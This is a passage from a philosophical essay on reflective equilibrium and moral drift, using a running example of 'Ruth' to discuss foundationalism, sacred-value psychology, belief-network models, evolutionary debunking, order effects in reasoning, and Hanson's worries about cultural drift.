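Foundations with some moral content are easier to doubt, and a person may give up several weak ones together. Suppose ten of Ruth's foundational judgments each have a weight of 1, and she could gain 6 points of coherence by adopting a principle that contradicts all ten. She would lose 10 points of weight, so she keeps the judgments. Then she reads an argument that they all come from the same unreliable source, and she halves their weights. She would now lose only 5 points, so she adopts the principle and gives up all ten.

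Singer's evolutionary argument about the footbridge could have this effect. *Fresh Air?*, an article about this kind of scepticism, distinguishes objections that affect only some intuitions from objections that threaten intuitions in general. For someone relying on weak foundations, even an objection that affects only some intuitions could remove every judgment that conflicted with a particular principle.

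An abstract foundation can require enormous changes. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick's axiom that one person's good matters no more than another's. They argue that evolution can explain why we favour our relatives and our own group, but would hardly have made us care equally about strangers. They think we accept the axiom because we can reason, so the evolutionary explanation that discredits many ordinary intuitions does not discredit it. Someone who starts from this axiom hardly needs Ruth's chain. If a distant child's good matters as much as her own, she can argue almost directly for b5.

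She also loses a way to resist the drift. A reasoner who finds b5 unbelievable can normally conclude that one of her premises is false. If the axiom is a strong foundation, she can't reject it, however bad its consequences look. Someone who wants to stay near her starting point would therefore be worse off with an infallible abstract axiom than with no foundations. Modest foundational beliefs about particular cases would serve her better, provided that she has enough of them and they don't all support the same conclusion, but Ruth had only one, about the pond.

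This weakens the argument that foundations keep a reasoner near her starting point. Even if Ruth needs a foundation to have a good epistemic reason to stop, she may have one and still not stop. But none of this refutes foundationalism, which is a theory of what justifies beliefs. A foundationalist who reasons carefully from a self-evident axiom to b5 can say that she has ended up where she should be.

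### Do people keep the moral beliefs they hold most firmly?

Psychologists have studied several kinds of firmly held moral belief without asking whether they are foundational in the philosophers' sense. Philip Tetlock has studied sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other ordinary goods. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues had people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on other things the hospital needed. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose between two children who both needed a transplant, they thought better of him for taking longer.

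People who react like this may refuse to consider the first step of a chain, which would prevent a good deal of drift. But the reaction depends on how the choice is described. Tetlock found that many people who objected to a market in human organs softened their opposition when they heard that it would save lives and that there would be safeguards for the poor. Similarly, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) that people were less likely to call a value absolute after they had tried to think of counterexamples.

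Jeremy Ginges and colleagues tested sacred values in a real conflict in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007). They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 46 percent of whom said it was never permissible to give up any part of the Land of Israel. The settlers considered hypothetical peace deals that would require giving up nearly all of the occupied territory. Adding an American subsidy of a billion dollars a year for a hundred years made the settlers with the absolute view angrier about the deal. But their opposition wasn't completely fixed, and it weakened when the Palestinians would also give up something they held sacred.

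Moral conviction is the sense that an opinion is about right and wrong and not just about taste or convention. In *Opposing Torture*, Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Linda Skitka (2012) put people who opposed torturing suspected terrorists into a group whose other members seemed to support it. Those with stronger moral convictions gave way less, even after the researchers accounted for other aspects of attitude strength. But the study tested resistance to group pressure, whereas Ruth changed her mind because of arguments that started from something she already believed. A strong moral conviction about the pond might well make her more open to those arguments.

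Moral conviction can make a belief harder to change without making it any better justified. In *Making It Moral*, Andrew Luttrell and colleagues (2016) reported three experiments in which they led some participants to see one of their attitudes as based on morality and others to see it as based on something else. In two of the experiments, participants then read a persuasive message. Those who saw their attitude as moral changed it less, although being led to see it that way had taught them nothing new about the issue.

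A belief might also be stable because of its connections with others. In the blog post *a different take on coherence in ethics*, Levine suggests thinking of a person's moral beliefs as a network, where a belief is more foundational the more it supports other beliefs and the less support it gets from them. Being foundational is then a matter of degree, which researchers could in principle measure. But this describes how much other beliefs depend on a belief, not whether that belief has any credibility of its own.

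Mark Brandt and Willem Sleegers (2021) simulated networks of political attitudes and identities in *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics*. They used an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each belief is either for or against something, and connected beliefs tend to line up. In a standard version of the model, the chance that a belief keeps its present position when it next updates is

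1 / (1 + e^(−2S))

where S is the total strength of its links to beliefs that agree with it, minus the total strength of its links to beliefs that don't.

As an illustration, with numbers that don't come from Brandt and Sleegers, suppose every link has a strength of 0.5. A belief with one neighbour, which agrees with it, has a 73 percent chance of staying as it is. With six neighbours that all agree, the chance is 99.8 percent, so central beliefs are very stable at first. But if outside influences change four of the six neighbours, the chance falls to 12 percent, and when the central belief does change, it influences every belief connected to it. A well-connected belief can therefore stay the same for a long time despite small changes nearby and then change suddenly.

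Their simulations reproduced several known patterns in political opinion, but a simulation can't establish that people's central moral beliefs are more stable. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022) studied real attitudes in *Belief System Networks Can Be Used to Predict Where to Expect Dynamic Constraint*. They reported that the structure of a network of attitudes helps predict where a change in one attitude brings changes in others ("dynamic constraint"). This fits the idea that beliefs hold one another in place and the idea that a change in one belief can spread to the rest equally well.

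### Being stable and being right

If firmness comes from labels and connections, why should a reasoner respect it? Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, thinks the main virtue of a considered judgment is that it remains stable under reflection, which means it survives argument, imagination and knowledge of where it came from. Suppose you feel there is something morally wrong with a friend who often cycles to work, and then learn that a hypnotist has made you feel disgust at the word "often". You would drop the judgment, however strong the feeling was. But learning that we care about children because we are mammals who raise a few young at a time doesn't make most of us care any less.

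Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath had argued, much as Brandt did, that reflection of this kind isn't enough unless the initial judgments are fairly credible for some other reason. Lenman accepts that this is a problem for anyone who thinks moral truths exist independently of us, but he doesn't think they do. He sees moral inquiry as a way for people to work out terms for living together, and he follows Bernard Williams in holding that our moral intuitions need to be ours but needn't be correct in some ultimate sense.

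On Lenman's view, Ruth can ask whether she would still reject b3 after thinking it through with the people around her. If she would, her verdict has the best support it could have, and it doesn't need a foundation. Kelly and McGrath would ask why anyone should trust the judgments that she and her neighbours started with, since a whole community could reflect calmly for years and remain wrong.

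## When is a large change an improvement?

If a community can reflect calmly for years and remain wrong, a penalty on revision could make matters worse. Anything that keeps Ruth close to her verdict about the pond would also keep a slaveholder close to his belief in slavery. Suppose Amos grows up with six verdicts about how he may treat the people he owns, and only one of them is right. His verdicts form a chain like Ruth's, so each correction makes his beliefs 1 point more coherent. If he counts the penalty from the start, as Ruth did, he also stops after two changes. Three of his verdicts are still false, because the penalty depends on how many changes he makes and not on where they lead.

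Whether such a rule is worth having depends on how often a revision for coherence replaces a false belief with a true one. If 60 percent of revisions do this and the other 40 percent do the reverse, a person gains one true belief on average after five revisions but only 0.4 after two. If the percentages are swapped, she loses one true belief on average after five revisions, and stopping after two avoids most of that loss.

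Nobody knows the real percentage, and it depends partly on where the person begins. If Amos reversed one of his six verdicts at random, he would correct a mistake five times out of six. Almost any change would improve terrible moral beliefs, so when people who hold them come to hold better ones, we can't conclude without further evidence that coherence explains much of the improvement.

Protecting only the beliefs a person is surest of may not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who is also somewhat drawn to equality and liberty, though without much confidence. Rawls's rule of setting aside hesitant judgments would exclude the judgments most likely to change that person's mind. Hayward's similar example is a medieval samurai, whose surest convictions would be about honour. If he reasoned only from those, he might reject the beliefs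 about helping others that he shares with us.

### The man who thinks he must kill at random

In 2010 Kelly and McGrath imagined someone who starts with the judgment that killing people at random is morally required. He may be calm, well informed and sure of himself, with nothing to gain from the killings, so this counts as a considered judgment. If he holds it firmly enough, he can adjust his other beliefs until everything fits, and he will reach equilibrium still holding it.

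One way to stop him is to admit only beliefs that are already justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the method reject this because they think reflection itself should settle which beliefs are justified. They have offered other replies.

Scanlon thinks that a person's justification comes mainly from the process of identifying her judgments, learning more about them, and perhaps changing them as she looks for principles that would account for them. A man with otherwise ordinary beliefs who went through this process would almost certainly stop believing in random killing, because he would have to reconcile it with what he thinks about his own children. But Kelly and McGrath can describe a man whose other beliefs are just as strange, or who would give up any of them first. Scanlon also holds, in a passage that Hayward quotes, that the force of reaching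 equilibrium depends on the "substantive merits" of the judgments made along the way. This implies that the man's belief in random killing is unjustified, but only because his judgments are bad, so being in equilibrium is no longer enough to justify anyone's beliefs.

Knight (2017) compares the killer to a scientist with an unshakable commitment to creationism, who follows scientific procedure and still reaches unreasonable conclusions. We would blame the commitment, not the procedure. The comparison is partly fair, but the creationist keeps encountering fossils, which exist whatever he believes. The killer can test his moral judgment only against his other beliefs, and no observation will contradict it directly.

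Yuri Cath (2016) accepts more of the objection. Cath suggests that if someone starts with beliefs radically different from ours, it may not be unreasonable for them to reach an equilibrium that looks perverse to us. This reply seems the most candid, and it distinguishes being reasonable from being right. But it also means that Ruth can't infer that her beliefs have improved from the fact that they are perfectly coherent.

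Foundationalists have an advantage here over anyone who wants to protect whatever a person began with, because they can say that the killer's judgment never had any independent credibility, however firmly he holds it. The killer may not be able to tell, because the judgment may seem as obvious to him as the one about the pond seems to Ruth. Drift might even be his best hope. If he came to exempt children, then their parents, then anyone who objects, his beliefs would improve through steps that strong resistance to revision would have blocked.

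### Does coherence lead towards the truth?

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. If they are right, a large change is an improvement when it brings someone's beliefs closer to those truths. Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that realists can't count on reflection to do this.

Street's argument starts from evolution. People tend to think that they have special duties to their children and should repay favours, and these tendencies helped our ancestors to reproduce. If we had evolved more like lions, males might have felt that killing another male's offspring was called for. Street asks realists whether natural selection has anything to do with moral truth. If it doesn't, then letting it shape our moral beliefs is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, and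 we would reach the truth only by luck.

A realist can answer that reflection lets us correct for evolution's influence on our value judgments. Street replies that we can examine some value judgments only by relying on others. If evolution has contaminated all of them, it has also contaminated the ones we use to examine the rest, so no amount of reflection will remove the contamination. On this view, Ruth's five careful revisions might have taken her from one set of mistakes to another.

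Some realists hold that people can grasp moral truths by reflection, independently of evolutionary influences. McKay (2023) rejects this in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, arguing that moral reflection depends on a grasp of moral properties that itself evolved.

Realists have a better reply, which Hayward sets out and mostly accepts. Evolution favoured cooperation and some concern for others. If moral truth has a lot to do with these, evolution can explain how we came to have some true moral beliefs. This explanation assumes that morality is roughly as we suppose, but the usual explanation of why our eyesight is reliable similarly assumes that the world is roughly as it looks. Street wants to doubt our moral beliefs without doubting science, so she can't easily object to this kind of assumption.

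Street also argues against realists who say that we evolved to recognize moral truths because recognizing them was useful. She thinks that biologists don't need moral truths to explain why we evolved to make moral judgments. Someone who judges that she should repay a favour is more likely to repay it, much as a reflex makes people pull their hands away from a hot surface, and that effect alone could have helped our ancestors. But the reply that Hayward accepts requires only that what evolution favoured overlaps with what is right, not that moral truths caused anything.

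The overlap is far from complete, because evolution also favoured nepotism and indifference to strangers. Hayward notes that many of our ancestors accepted both, and that different cultures have arrived at very different moral principles, which a realist can't think are all true. He concludes that we should expect our starting beliefs to mix truth and error, and then asks whether reflection could separate them.

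Moral beliefs differ from the reports of Van Cleve's witnesses, who are fairly reliable and so more likely to be right when they agree. The witnesses are answering the same question, so two true answers have to match. Moral beliefs usually answer different questions. Hayward says that liberty matters, but that insisting on it can look unsavoury to someone thinking about equality. Favouring your own children is good, but it can seem regrettable from the standpoint of justice. If a reasoner drops whichever of two beliefs fits worse with the rest, she may be dropping a true one.

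He also sees no reason to expect the moral truth to be simple or systematic. It might contain many independent duties that often conflict, with no general principle behind them. Simple theories have often turned out to be true in science, but there is no comparable record in ethics. The belief that morality must be systematic is one of our starting beliefs, so it is no more reliable than the others. If it contradicts many untidy moral judgments, a reasoner could restore consistency most easily by giving up that belief and keeping the judgments.

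A realist might answer that Ruth treats claims alike when she can find no difference between them that matters, not for the sake of elegance. This reply relies on supervenience, the principle that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Hayward accepts a principle of this kind. But it gives Ruth little support, because her cases do differ in other ways, such as how far away the child is. Whether distance matters is itself a moral question, and she can't settle it just by noticing that her beliefs would be tidier if it didn't.

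Hayward thinks it is hard to deny that revising our moral views for coherence has improved them, and he doesn't conclude that people should stop trying to be coherent. He suggests that the improvement may have nothing to do with a truth independent of us. A coherent, systematic outlook helps people work out more quickly what to do, explain themselves to others, cooperate, and live with less guilt and anxiety. He thinks these advantages make sense if ethics is a practical tool or a matter of what people can rationally accept. A realist who believes in moral truths beyond the natural world has to admit that philosophers' systems may contain as much error as instinct or tradition.

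If coherence is a practical aim, Ruth can weigh its benefits against what she gives up for it. By the time she reaches b5, her beliefs are very coherent, but she is about as badly off as the refugees. She might reasonably settle for 12 points if that lets her keep a winter coat. But usefulness is an awkward measure of improvement too. A coherent outlook could spare the members of a slave-owning society a great deal of anxiety, so we would have to ask whose purposes it served.

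### A standard that moves

Copp objects that the method's standard of justification drifts. Suppose Ruth is in equilibrium in January and rejects b3. By June she has reached a new equilibrium and accepts b3, though nothing has changed about the famine, the relief agencies or her clothes. If equilibrium justifies a belief, she was justified in rejecting b3 in January and is justified in accepting it in June. Critics worry that no one can use such a method to decide what to believe.

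As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rawls allowed that even one person might reach more than one equilibrium, and that the "course of reflection itself" might affect which principles she settles on. He set this problem aside by calling the study of reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that doesn't presuppose objective moral truths.

Knight (2006) gives realists their own answer, that equilibria can drift while the moral facts stay fixed. A belief may become better justified for Ruth as more of her judgments come to support it, even though whether it is true never changes. Similarly, someone may have no good reason to believe a mathematical conjecture on Monday and an excellent one on Friday, after she has found a proof, although the mathematical facts haven't changed.

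Knight is right that the two are compatible, but the comparison with mathematics also reveals a problem. Unlike a proof, coherence often doesn't rule out the opposite conclusion. In case C, a coin toss determined which of two contradictory endings the computer agent reached. Ruth's change of mind by June may be progress, or it may have come about by chance in the same way, and she needs a way to tell which.

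### Checking the steps, and checking the judge

Scanlon recommends that when someone has reached a different equilibrium from yours, you look for where you diverged. You may have started with different judgments, adjusted them differently, or considered different principles. At each of these points, you ask whether you made the better decision or should now revise it. Scanlon doesn't assume that the other person is justified just because they are well informed and have searched conscientiously. But if you find nothing wrong with how either of you reached your view, he is willing to say that the two conflicting views are equally justified.

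Ruth can do the same with her earlier self. Suppose she accepted b3 because she believed the relief agency could put any amount of money to good use, and she has since learned that it can't. She can use the audit to find which step to retrace. She could also discover a step she took only because of a principle she has since abandoned.

But she carries out the audit with her present beliefs. Each of her five revisions seemed justified when she made it and will probably seem justified again now that she accepts all six claims. She may also misremember what she used to think, as the students in the lawsuit experiments did. She could make the audit harder to pass by writing down her reasons as she makes each revision and later giving the notes to a friend who still accepts only the claim about the pond.

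An audit is less useful after a sudden conversion of the kind DePaul allows, because the convert's new beliefs don't develop from her old ones. As with drift, one can doubt whether she is better informed or merely different. DePaul requires that her experience of life not have left her judgment naive or corrupted, but that is a test of the person rather than of the steps in her revision.

It can therefore catch gradual changes that an audit would miss, such as the fading of Ruth's horror at the slaughterhouse. Even if every revision she makes afterwards is faultless, we still want to know whether the job corrupted her judgment or cured her of squeamishness.

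We can't tell whether a large change in moral belief is an improvement without some view about which experiences make people better judges, and a convert is likely to disagree with her earlier self about this. She will say that she used to be naive, while her earlier self would have said that she has been led astray. They might still agree about the obvious ways judgment can be damaged. Both would distrust a conversion that came after a week without sleep, or under a teacher who forbade her to talk to anyone else.

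### Taking the arguments in another order

Ruth could also check whether she would have reached the same moral beliefs by another route. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay written from an anti-realist position, describes ideal conditions for this check. A thinker with an extremely capable AI adviser runs simulated copies of her younger self through different introductions to moral philosophy, with some reading Parfit or Singer early and others late. If the copies reach different conclusions, that suggests something in the way she reflects is unreliable.

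Ruth would have to let each copy finish revising its beliefs. Suppose she hears one argument for each of her five disputed claims, and accepts a claim only if doing so makes her beliefs more coherent at that moment. If she hears the arguments in order from b1 to b5, she accepts all five claims. If she hears them from b5 to b1, she rejects the first four she hears, because each would fit badly with her other verdicts, and accepts only b1. After one round, the two orders leave her with different verdicts on four claims. But if she repeats the backward list, she accepts b2 in the second round and all five claims by the end of the fifth, so the order affects only how long she takes to accept them all.

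In other circumstances it could matter permanently. The essay mentions the possibility that people become more attached to their principles each time they reach an equilibrium. Suppose Ruth had first thought about Timmerman's Lisa, who passes drowning children every day of her life, and become firmly attached to the view that nobody has to go on giving forever. If that gave her rejection of b3 more than 3 points of extra weight, she would never accept b3, whatever she read afterwards.

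Someone whose conclusions depend on the order in which they hear the arguments has a reason to be less confident in all of those conclusions, although some orders may be better than others. For example, it is probably wiser to learn the facts about a famine before hearing the slogans. Reaching the same conclusion in every order is only limited evidence that it is right, because the person starts with the same beliefs each time, and changing the order does not expose faults in those beliefs. The man who believes in random killing might reach the same conclusion whichever argument he heard first.

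Trying the arguments in every order is also impractical. Six arguments have 720 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, and a person can't unhear the arguments to try them in another order. Researchers can compare people who met the same cases in different orders, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman did with philosophers, but nobody controls the order in which someone meets arguments over a lifetime of reading.

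### Guarding convictions or keeping an open mind

None of these tests is decisive, so a person also has to decide how far to let reflection change her. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* contrasts two strategies. The conservative strategy is to guard some opinions against change, which turns them into convictions. The open-minded strategy is to learn as much as possible before forming any convictions. Most people do something in between, and the essay advises nearly everyone against either extreme.

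Keeping an open mind also requires judgment, so it is not necessarily the safer choice. Someone planning years of reflection has to decide whom to talk to, which arguments to hear first, and how far to trust herself once the experience has changed her. She may be much more confident that cruelty is wrong than that she could make all these decisions well. She may also meet arguments that persuade by exploiting quirks of the human mind. The essay imagines a sweet so delicious that many people who taste it become willing to give up all their other values for more, a change that might feel to them like being convinced.

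A reader who commented on the essay doubted that anyone could safely guard a conviction. The reader asked why someone who later heard a persuasive argument against her conviction wouldn't change her mind. She could refuse to listen, but the reader thought this might damage her whole system of beliefs. The reply was that a conviction needn't be so rigid. It is an opinion that someone is very confident she won't give up, and if she does, she wants to do so through a process she endorses.

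Amos could give the same reasonable-sounding defense, since he too is confident about his views and would like to protect them from clever abolitionists. *A principled conservative impulse* points out that many important moral truths sounded "ridiculous" to past generations, so we should be slow to dismiss a well-supported view because it sounds weird. It also concedes, much as Neurath did, that nobody can question everything at once.

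The open-minded strategy has the opposite weakness, because it may never end. If there are moral truths to find, she should form a conviction when she can see the answer. If there aren't, that moment may never come, and she will have to commit herself to something or accept that her values remain partly undefined. The essay suggests that she is in a better position to commit herself once she can describe rival views well enough to pass for someone who holds them. Amos would probably fail that test. He might also ask who gains from his conclusions, since he has an obvious stake in slavery, and that alone prevents his judgments about it from counting as considered judgments.

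### When a whole society changes its values

The economist Robin Hanson worries about moral change in entire societies, and thinks most of it today is making them less able to survive. He calls this cultural drift, which includes fashion and random change as well as series of revisions that each seem justified. He thinks gains in logical consistency usually play only a small part in it.

Hanson argues that the world used to have many separate cultures, whose values changed slowly. Cultures with harmful norms tended to lose out, and others copied the successful ones. Now much of the world shares a single culture whose values change quickly, so there is little competition to weed out mistakes. He also thinks that conscience, which people treat as direct evidence about morality, comes mostly from our genes and from parents, teachers and other role models. At best, then, our moral feelings show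 that a view has survived for a long time, which a newly fashionable view has not. He would rely much more on market forecasts of how well a society will do.

Hanson judges moral change by whether it is adaptive, meaning that it helps genes and cultures survive and spread. But norms can be both adaptive and wrong, as Hayward points out about nepotism. A culture that looks after its own members may well outlast one that feeds distant refugees, but this wouldn't make it morally better. If slavery made Amos's society rich and powerful, abolishing it could have been maladaptive and still a great moral improvement.

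Hanson can answer that a society that collapses won't pass on its better values to anyone. That is a good reason to care about survival, but it makes survival necessary for lasting improvement, not a measure of it. His claim about the present is also hard to check, because a civilization can take centuries to fail and historians might never agree on whether its morals contributed.
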